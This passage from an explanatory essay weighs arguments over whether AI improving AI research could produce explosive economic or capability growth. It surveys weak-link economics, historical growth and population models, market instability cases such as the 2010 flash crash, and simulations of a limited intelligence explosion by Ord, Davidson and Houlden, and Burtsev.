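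| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The first tenfold improvement in AI makes the project more than five times faster. The second doesn't even double its speed, and later improvements can save at most the remaining 0.9 hours. The human part grows from a tenth of the time to nearly all of it. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described the same effect across whole economies, in which industries that become more productive get cheaper and shrink as a share of spending, so slow-improving services come to dominate. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in American data that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed overall productivity growth. Computers are an extreme case. Jones's slides show that information technology has earned only about 3%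 to 4.5% of national income since 1985, because its price fell about as quickly as its use spread.

The table also shows that the argument is vulnerable if AI can take over the last few hours of work, which affect the limit far more than the first 90. If AI could do 99 of the 100 hours, the limit would be a 100-fold speed-up, and if it could do all 100 there would be no limit.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to research. If every research task is essential, automating some of them once makes research more productive but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth can stay steady forever, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With plausible values ($\beta$ at 3 and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3), automating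 2% of the remaining research tasks a year keeps ideas growing by almost 1% a year with no new researchers. Automation can therefore continue indefinitely, and get arbitrarily close to complete, without causing explosive growth.

Aghion and colleagues' paper allows for an explosion, though people sometimes cite it as though it ruled one out. In its equations, income becomes infinite in finite time once AI performs *every* research task. If tasks can substitute for one another more easily, this can happen with only part of the work automated.

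### How slow is slow?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on weak links. They ask how much the economy would gain if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share $s$ of GDP, with everything else unchanged. The answer depends on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Output rises by the factor

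$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Software is about 2% of the American economy. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, infinite free software would make the country 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP. If AI could do all of it, GDP would rise by 19% with $\sigma$ at their preferred value of 0.3 and by 50% with $\sigma$ at 0.5, and it would more than triple with $\sigma$ at 0.75.

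These numbers are surprisingly small, partly because holding everything else unchanged leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were just as productive there, the 19% could rise to as much as 78%. That figure is too high for the short run, because accountants can't quickly become electricians, but some of them would over a decade or two.

Jones and Tonetti then model two scenarios in which automation and research feed each other over time. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been at constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

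The second scenario starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about double the long-run American rate, so its dates are best read as years after a jump in growth that has not shown up in the economy. The numbers are also still changing, and by May 2026 the figure for 2040 in Jones's slides had risen to 13%. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task on a long list, a step they call "heroic". If ChatGPT overstated the pace by a factor of two, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

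The slow scenario is closer to the fast one than it looks. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of increasing returns that works like loop strength, with a threshold at 1. In the slow scenario it is 0.95, which gives a long-run growth rate of 19% a year. Growth stays near 2% for decades only because the economy takes so long to reach that rate. Small differences near 1 have large effects. At 0.9 the long-run rate would be 9%, and at 1 there would be no steady rate.

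Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects general-purpose robots to match human workers around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a century of machines that each did one job, and a system that learns many jobs at once could automate the remaining tasks much faster. Any remaining weak links would then be things like energy, not the difficulty of replacing people.

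That is the right place to challenge the model, but the evidence offered is thin. Bayesian Investor relies partly on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests and assumes that the trend carries over to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused dementia patient through the night, and we can't infer much from progress at programming about how soon a robot will do either.

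### Slow adoption

Even a capable machine takes time to change an economy. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the historian Paul David's study of how factories switched to electricity, a transition that was not complete until the 1940s. Owners got most of the benefit only after they redesigned their buildings and working methods around the new motors. More recently, self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US government held a race for them in 2005.

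In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general account of AI on this kind of history. They distinguish three stages, in which new AI methods are invented, useful products are developed, and people and organisations adopt those products. Each stage has its own pace, and adoption depends on how quickly people can change habits, rules and institutions. They therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In a follow-up later that year, they explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. Electricity, which transformed the world, is also a normal technology in their sense.

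This argument is persuasive for hospitals and courts but much weaker for an AI company, whose programmers need no new building or licence to use their own model. Cunningham and colleagues also consider that AI might become much better at the narrow skills that speed up AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. The feedback loop could then accelerate while the rest of the economy barely changed, and GDP would give little warning. Coey (2025) similarly argues that AI could radically change large sectors of the economy while total growth stayed low.

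Slow adoption would still eventually limit how much hardware the laboratories could buy, because they pay for chips partly with revenue from customers. The laboratories may also be slow to adopt AI themselves, keeping people in the process after AI could replace them. But a company that already has its chips can keep improving its software while its customers are still changing their procurement rules.

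### Hanson and Thorstad

In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that most innovations are small, numerous, and spread across the whole economy, so any one team depends on thousands of advances that others make. Suppose a project produces 2% of the innovations in its field. If it became ten times as productive, the field would advance only 18% faster, and the project would still need the other 98% from outside. To pull far ahead, it would have to find an unusually large innovation. Hanson has since argued that AI looks no different from other fields in this respect, because citations are spread across papers in much the same way in most disciplines, with no sign that AI depends more on a few giant discoveries.

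This is a good argument against one project secretly overtaking the world. It is a weaker argument against fast progress in AI as a whole, because a large number of AI researchers could produce small innovations, as Favaro and Clark expect.

The philosopher David Thorstad collected several of these objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a paper that circulated from 2022 and answers Good, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. He argues that claims of such fast and sustained growth need unusually strong evidence, which the published arguments don't supply. He adds that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that computing eventually meets physical limits. Like Yudkowsky, he cites chess, where exponential increases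 in computing power raise ratings only linearly.

Thorstad's strongest argument is about the burden of proof, since neither Good nor Bostrom measured how strong the feedback would be. The chess example is weaker because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every extra 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning, and someone who preferred that scale could use the same data to argue the opposite. Thorstad's case also does not rule out a steep but short rise, which would be enough to cause most of the trouble Amodei describes.

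### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, released in 2015 and published in revised form in 2021, starts from the conditions under which computers could drive explosive growth. If computers were replacing people, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be earning a rising share of income, and information technology should be making up a rising share of capital.

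Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and the trends that did point toward a singularity were so slow that it would be about a century away. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

His data come from before AI systems did any appreciable share of AI research, so his result describes a period that has ended. It was also less reassuring than it seemed at the time. Jones and Tonetti ran three versions of their slow scenario. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes; in another, some tasks always need people and growth fades; the third falls in between. The growth rates of all three are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

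## The view that ordinary economic change is also unstable

Ordinary economic change also has plenty of positive feedback. The CORE Econ textbook unit that explains how a market corrects itself also describes markets that do the opposite. If house prices rise and buyers expect them to keep rising, demand for houses goes up instead of down, and prices climb further. Harrod saw a similar danger in firms' orders for machines.

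On this view, economies were already prone to runaway feedback before AI. Past episodes have played out over minutes, years and, more controversially, thousands of years, and how they ended matters as much as the fact that they happened.

### Prices that never settle

Economists usually assume that a good's price rises when buyers want more of it than sellers offer, and falls when they want less. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, showed that prices can follow this rule and never settle. Scarf's simplest economy has three people and three goods, which could be bread, butter and jam. A baker owns one unit of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and butter. A dairy farmer owns one unit of butter and wants equal amounts of butter and jam. A jam maker owns one unit of jam and wants equal amounts of jam and bread. Supply matches demand for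 all three goods only when their prices are equal.

Suppose butter doubles in price. The baker can now afford only a third of a unit of butter instead of half. But the farmer, who is now richer, keeps more of the butter and sells only a third of a unit. Supply and demand for butter still match, so nothing pushes its price back down. The price of jam rises because the farmer wants more of it, and the price of bread falls because the baker has to sell more of it. The disturbance moves from butter to jam to bread and back to butter, and never dies away.

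The cycle doesn't grow either, so prices fail to settle but don't run away. Scarf thought such instability was "relatively common" but offered three ways to read the result. Real markets might behave like this, and it might even explain part of the business cycle. The price rule might be wrong, since it leaves out saving and interest. Or the combinations of tastes that cause the instability might be rare. Prices do settle if raising the price of any one good makes people want more of every other good, which is not true of bread and butter when people only eat them together.

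Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same equilibrium can be stable under one rule for adjusting prices and unstable under another. But the cycle is not just a product of Scarf's rule. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), people traded in a laboratory auction that did not use that rule, and average prices still cycled in the direction that Scarf's model predicts.

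### Winning by an early lead

The economist Brian Arthur studied markets in which whoever is ahead tends to get further ahead. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody has a habit of driving on either side. At first drivers choose at random. Once many more drivers happen to be using one side, driving on the other becomes dangerous, and soon everyone uses the same side. A small chance event, such as a dog running into the road on the first morning, might decide which side that is.

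Arthur's model of competing technologies works the same way. Suppose half of all buyers think technology A is worth 10 points more than B, the other half think the reverse, and every purchase makes the chosen technology worth one point more to later buyers. The lead shifts with the order in which buyers happen to arrive. Once A is more than 10 purchases ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and B never sells again. If popularity instead made a technology worse, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites, the less popular technology would become more attractive and the two would share the market in predictable proportions.

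This feedback ends by itself when the winner has the whole market. The harm can last much longer, because the winner may be the worse technology, and Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. In practice, lock-in is probably less certain than the model implies. Nobody in the model owns or prices the technologies, whereas a real company with a better product could sell at a loss until it caught up. The model also concerns which technology wins, and a market can grow at an ordinary rate even when the winner is very hard to predict.

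### Credit booms

Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, argued that long periods of prosperity make an economy unstable. He sorted borrowers by whether their income covers their debts. Someone who buys a building with a $1 million loan at 5% interest owes $50,000 in interest a year. If the rent covers the interest and repays the loan, the owner is using what Minsky called hedge finance. If the rent is $60,000, it covers the interest but not the repayment, so the owner needs a new loan when the old one falls due, which Minsky called speculative finance. If the rent is only $40,000, the owner has to borrow more or sell something just to pay the interest, which Minsky called Ponzi finance.

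In Minsky's account, an economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers tends to correct itself, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify disturbances. Over a long boom, the first kind of economy gradually turns into the second. If the central bank then raises interest rates to fight inflation and the rate on a $1 million loan reaches 7%, an owner who collects $60,000 a year in rent owes $70,000 in interest and can no longer pay. Such owners try to sell, which pushes down building prices and puts other borrowers in trouble too.

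Bankruptcy can end the process by writing off debts that borrowers will never repay, but the lenders then bear the loss and may fail in turn. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, after years of bank failures. A central bank can act as lender of last resort, lending to banks that would otherwise have to sell their assets. Government deficits also help. In Minsky's simplified economy, total profits equal investment plus the deficit, so public borrowing can hold profits up when investment collapses. Minsky thought that such interventions had made a repeat of 1929–33 much less likely, but had also biased the economy towards inflation.

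Minsky called the two main claims "theorems", but he argued for them in words and gave no figure for how much speculative debt an economy can withstand. The claims explain how a boom can turn into a crash better than they explain when it will happen.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a much faster runaway, and investigators could follow it second by second. American share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the regulators' finding that the program was set to make up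 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.

That rule helped create the feedback. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second stretch these firms traded 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Trading volume rose although few lasting buyers had appeared, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. At 9% of volume, for instance, the program would sell 900 contracts a minute if volume were 10,000 a minute, and 4,500 if it were 50,000.

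By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and kept selling until 2:51, but enough buyers had returned to absorb the remaining sales while the price rose.

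Individual shares had no comparable market-wide pause, and many kept falling after the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some sellers were ordinary investors whose brokers had standing orders to sell if the price dropped. The exchanges later cancelled these trades and worked with the SEC on new pauses for individual shares.

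The contrast between the two markets suggests that the pause helped, but one afternoon is too little evidence to prove it, and prices were so low that buyers might have returned anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind. They also conclude that the high-speed firms made the crash worse but did not cause it, and that such events probably do little lasting damage to how well markets work.

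These cases count against the idea that economies are stable by nature. They also show that people can survive positive feedback, often with help from someone outside the loop, such as an exchange that can stop trading or a central bank that can create money. (The record is biased, since nobody would be around to study a runaway that killed everyone.) But none of them disturbed the long-run growth rate for long. Even after the Great Depression, American income per person returned to roughly its old 2% growth path. Someone who expects gradual change can accept everything Scarf, Arthur and Minsky wrote and still cite that steady growth as evidence. A stronger challenge to their view is that steady growth may be fairly recent.

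### More people, more ideas

Around 10,000 BC the world had perhaps 4 million people. If the population had grown by even 0.1% a year, it would have reached about 88 billion by the year 1. Growth must therefore have been far slower than it is today, and at some point it sped up.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration with two assumptions. For most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed, so each improvement led to a larger population until income per person was back where it started. And each person had about the same chance of inventing something. An idea isn't used up when more people use it, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast, and all of them can benefit. More people found more ideas, and more ideas fed more people. The growth rate of the population $N$ is then proportional to the population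 itself:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = kN.$$

This is the earlier growth equation with the exponent $p$ equal to 2, so its solution reaches infinity at a finite date. The table compares Kremer's figures with what the equation gives when $k$ is 0.52 percentage points per billion people, about the value Kremer estimated.

| Year | World population (millions) | Yearly growth that followed | Growth from the equation |
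|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The equation fits well until 1960, especially given how simple it is. Growth was less smooth than it looks in the table, because it stopped or reversed during the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

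Kremer's second test uses the rising seas at the end of the last ice age, which cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and they did. By 1500 the Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, where people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of that exact order arising by luck at 1 in 120.

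Five regions are a small sample, though, and they differed in more than size. The Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. The model also matches the regions' order better than it matches the numbers. To match the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer needs a $k$ more than six times as large as the one in the table, and even then the model gives the Americas only about a sixth of their actual density.

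In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected a similar curve forward and found that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, though the exact day was presumably a joke. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. At that size, Kremer's equation gives growth of more than 4% a year, but actual growth is below 1%. Growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

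The acceleration ended because people became richer and, beyond a certain income, had fewer children, not because of famine or government action. They had fewer children partly because higher wages and longer education made children more costly to raise. New ideas still increased output, but the extra output no longer led to more people who could find further ideas. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that studied the prospects for explosive growth, dates this change to the late 19th century.

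### One curve or several steps

Population stops being a good measure of progress when people use new technology to become richer instead of more numerous. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, therefore looked at estimates of total world output over two million years. In Hanson's preferred model, the economy passed through three modes, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial mode would eventually double it every 6.3 years.

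Each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. After another jump of similar size, output would double about every two weeks. That estimate is unreliable, because a slightly different formula fits the same data almost as well and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Growth has not yet reached even the industrial mode's rate, since world output took 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson attributes this to an unusually slow shift to the industrial mode.

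In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) instead fits a single accelerating curve, with random shocks to allow for plagues and lucky inventions. Using data on output since 10,000 BC, Roodman finds that one percent more output raised the growth rate by about 0.55%, so each doubling of the economy raised it by nearly half. This corresponds to an exponent $p$ of 1.55, slightly above the steepest of the three growth curves compared earlier. In the model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>.

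The tiny probability applies only if the model is right. Roodman is less certain than that, and points out that infinite output would break the laws of physics. The more useful conclusion is that the world economy may be less stable than its last two centuries suggest. It could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if it destroyed natural resources it depends on.

Roodman also argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth, because better technology and more people reinforce each other. The standard models produce steady growth only when something in them grows at a rate fixed from outside the model, as the workforce does in Solow's. Trammell and Korinek similarly describe constant growth as a "recent historical anomaly".

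### How much the ancient data can bear

Population estimates for the period before 200 BC are mostly educated guesses based on archaeology and anthropology rather than censuses. Kremer's three oldest figures come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000) objects that Deevey cited no sources for them and never published them in a peer-reviewed journal, and replaces them with estimates based partly on genetics.

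The studies are also not independent. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population, using a rule that links population growth to income per person. Hanson used De Long's series, and De Long's population figures were largely the ones Kremer had used. The similar acceleration in Hanson's output data and Kremer's population data is therefore much weaker confirmation than it seems.

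Kremer anticipated some of this. Random errors should hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes a population look small and its later growth look fast, while the theory predicts that smaller populations grow more slowly. The historians who compiled the main series also seem to have believed a different theory, in which population levels off after each great invention. Kremer found broadly the same result with three other sets of estimates. Population growth also accelerated before modern industry, averaging 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600.

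The long-run data are enough to show that growth sped up, but not what kind of curve it followed. Hanson's three modes miss the data by 1.7% on average, while the best single curve of von Foerster's type misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. The modes have more adjustable parameters, so they should fit better, but the gap is still a reason not to trust a date taken from any of these curves. The most reliable data, from the richest countries since the late 19th century, show no acceleration.

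### Closing the loop again

The loop between people and ideas can explain both the acceleration before about 1880 and the steadier growth since. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of Roodman's colleagues, argues that the most plausible growth models do not predict acceleration after 1880. In these models, as in Jones's, steady growth needs ever more researchers, and by then higher output no longer led to more researchers. If higher output did so again, growth could once more become faster than exponential.

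AI could restore that link. In his Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu points out that an economy with AI able to replace human workers could spend its output on more computing, run more AI researchers and use their ideas to produce still more. Trammell and Korinek add that this might happen eventually even if the machines never got cheaper. As long as a machine can do all of a worker's job at some price, rising wages will one day make it worth buying.

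The comparison with history holds only if AI can do essentially all of the research, since any part left to people could become a bottleneck. The AI feedback loop would also run much faster than the historical one, in which each cycle took at least as long as raising a child. At the growth rate of the year 1, world population would have taken over 1,200 years to double, so nobody alive then had to adjust to the acceleration.

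The two loops would probably also end differently. The first stopped because people wanted fewer children as they became richer, whereas a company that becomes richer from its AI researchers has a strong incentive to buy more of them.

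## The view that expects a fast but limited acceleration

The loop between people and ideas weakened because richer families had fewer children, and the AI loop could weaken without anyone choosing to slow it. Several researchers expect AI to speed up AI research sharply for a while, until the rounds of improvement can't get any quicker or further improvements become scarce. They accept that the feedback may become strong enough to accelerate progress, but doubt it would stay that strong for long.

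### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter turns

The growth equations used so far treat improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately starts helping with the next. Ord argues that this makes infinite growth look too easy. In real AI research, someone has to find an improvement and build it into a new system before that system can help find the next one. Microphone feedback also builds up in steps. If the microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each step takes about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap.

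A listener barely notices steps that short, but steps of months or years change the result. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one year. If the increase is instead added once a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but capability remains finite after any number of years because each step adds a finite amount.

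Reaching infinity by a given date therefore takes infinitely many turns before then, so the turns have to keep getting shorter. The table shows how many years a loop takes to complete a given number of turns if the first takes one year.

| Turns completed | Each turn half as long as the last | Turns of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years | Halving, but never below one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 1.96 |
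| 10 | 2.00 | 2.93 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 5.19 | 9.88 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 7.49 | 84.9 |
| Infinitely many | 2 | never | never |

In the first case, all the turns fit into two years. In the second, the generation time also shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the total time keeps rising. In the third, the loop almost matches the first for five turns, then falls far behind.

Infinitely many turns are still not enough if the gains fade too quickly. Gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to only 2, like the fading cough in the microphone example. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink, but their total eventually passes any number. Ord proves that a loop of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when

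$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite},$$

where $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th turn and $\Delta A_n$ is what it adds to capability. Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other.

Two of Ord's examples show that whether a model reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it grows within a human lifetime. In the first, the $n$th turn of the loop takes $1/n$ years and multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$. Starting from 1, capability reaches a 620-digit number after four turns, or just over two years, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, the $n$th turn adds only $1/n$ to capability, but the turns shrink very slightly faster, taking $1/n^{1.01}$ years, which is enough for capability to reach infinity. This takes about a century, and after the first 50 years capability has risen only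 from 1 to about 70.

A shrinking *doubling* time is not enough for infinite growth either. In the squaring example, capability grows 1,807-fold in the fifth year, doubling about every 34 days, although each turn still takes a full year.

### A floor under the generation time, and a ceiling

In Solomonoff's runaway, each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. This meets both of Ord's conditions only if the halving never stops. Ord thinks it will almost certainly stop, because every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum amount of time.

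The minimum time per loop varies widely. Ord estimates that replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and that designing a better way to pretrain models (the first and largest stage of training) takes months. Improving a model's scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools, can take seconds. But the shortest loops each change only a small part of the system, so they are unlikely to remove the limit on how fast it improves. An AI that kept rewriting its own scaffold while the model inside stayed the same would probably soon run out of useful changes.

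Once turns stop getting shorter, the shape of growth depends on what each turn adds. A fixed amount per turn gives a straight line, while a fixed percentage gives an exponential. Ord finds the second quite plausible and describes four phases that could follow from it:

1. Human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research and turns get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
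3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed.
4. Further improvements run short, and capability levels off.

If each turn raises capability by 50% and turns shorten from a year to a month, as in the last column of the table, growth rises from 50% a year to about 130-fold a year. An economist could call the third phase stable, since its growth rate is constant. That rate depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of six months, capability would only slightly more than double each year, and with a floor of one week it would rise more than a billion-fold. Ord's argument that a floor exists is convincing, but it doesn't show where the floor is.

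The ceiling in the fourth phase is just as uncertain. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic events far ahead. Silicon chips and neural networks may have much lower limits. Training data may lack knowledge that people rarely put into words. Progress might even stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in near-omniscience, or that every explosion would end at the same level.

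In July 2026 Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement "probably" won't set off an intelligence explosion, and stressed the "probably".

### A simulation of the burst

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to quantify a limited burst of progress. Their simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. After that, the company gets no more computing power and nobody pauses the work for safety checks. All progress comes from software, which includes algorithms, training data and anything else that improves AI without extra hardware. Better software supplies more AI labour, which improves the software again.

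Three inputs largely determine the result.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Loop strength at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because researchers duplicate one another's work and their experiments still need scarce computing power. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median. In an earlier survey on the same scenario, five AI researchers gave answers implying that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, and a simple economic model implied 15 times.

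Each doubling of software then lowers loop strength by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. A loop that starts at 1.2 falls below 1, and so stops accelerating progress, after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, while one that starts at 2.4 keeps accelerating it for more than half of them. At the median values, the first doubling makes the next one only about 3% quicker. Most of the speed-up in the median case therefore comes from the jump at the start, and the feedback mainly keeps progress from slowing again soon afterwards.

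Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. In about 40% of runs, three years of progress took four months or less. They define a year of progress as the combined gains from better software and more computing power in a recent year. They attribute half of those gains to each, so software alone would have to improve as much as it usually does in six years to produce three years of AI progress. For comparison, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart, as were ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

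They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. The 30-fold limit follows almost directly from the ceiling they assume on efficiency gains. They count a tenfold gain in efficiency as one year of progress, so fitting 30 years of progress into one would take a gain of 10<sup>30</sup>, and even their highest ceiling allows only 10<sup>16</sup>.

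That ceiling is mostly a guess. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and suppose that training the first AI able to automate its own research would take 10<sup>28</sup>. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap between the two at two to six powers of ten. They think a learner could be more efficient than a human brain because people see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on subjects irrelevant to AI research, and can't copy what they know into another head. Their guesses for these and several other factors multiply to between four and fourteen powers of ten, and they cut the top figure to ten in case they had counted some gains twice. No gain that large has happened yet. The efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 has improved 700-fold since 2019, which is less than three powers of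 ten.

Ord's generation time raises a further problem. The simulation assumes that software was already doubling every three months, with each improvement measured by how many extra AI workers it is worth. An eightfold speed-up shortens this to about 11 days. If a new model took three months to train, and improvements only took effect in new models, each model would have to bring eight doublings, or a 256-fold improvement, to sustain that pace. Some improvements, such as better scaffolds, need no retraining, but they would have to account for much of the progress.

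Davidson and Houlden tested a version that includes retraining, in which the AI systems use some of their software gains to shorten training. The results hardly changed, but this version halves training time whenever the pace of progress doubles, without the minimum that Ord expects. Another version starts earlier, when AI does only part of the research. It raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year to about a third, partly because it starts with a stronger feedback loop and a more distant ceiling.

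### Loops that weaken as they go

Burtsev derives a similar rise and fall from a model with a research frontier, the most that the current approach to AI can achieve. Capability $x$ is 0 today and 1 at the frontier. In the main examples, loop strength is

$$\frac{a\,\chi(x)\,(1-x)}{2}.$$

Here $a$ measures how much AI could help research if all its contributions reached the next system, and $\chi(x)$ is the share of those contributions that do. Burtsev assumes that this share rises from one half towards 1 as AI improves. The remaining distance to the frontier, $1-x$, shrinks at the same time, because each advance leaves less room for further ones. Loop strength therefore rises at first and later falls to zero.

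The table shows AI passing two thresholds. Burtsev sets artificial general intelligence (broad competence across many kinds of work) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Each turn of the loop takes half a year.

| $a$ | Loop strength today | Highest loop strength | Years to general intelligence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
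| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and, since nobody has measured $a$, picked values that produce different patterns, so the dates are not forecasts. Comparing the rows is more informative. With $a$ at 3, loop strength barely rises above 1 and drops back well before AI reaches general intelligence, but the gap between the thresholds still shrinks from 72 years to 12. Even the weak loop in the second row, whose strength never comes near 1, brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. With $a$ at 15, AI passes both thresholds during the same burst, less than six months apart, although the frontier is in the same place as in every other row.

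The length of a turn limits the burst here too. In Burtsev's model, a small lead can multiply by at most the loop strength in each turn, however much money or labour goes into the research. With a loop strength of 2 and half-year turns, a lead could at most quadruple in a year. A new architecture or training method could push the frontier outwards and make the loop stronger again. AI might then go through several bursts with slower periods between them, so a limit on one burst wouldn't necessarily limit the whole series.

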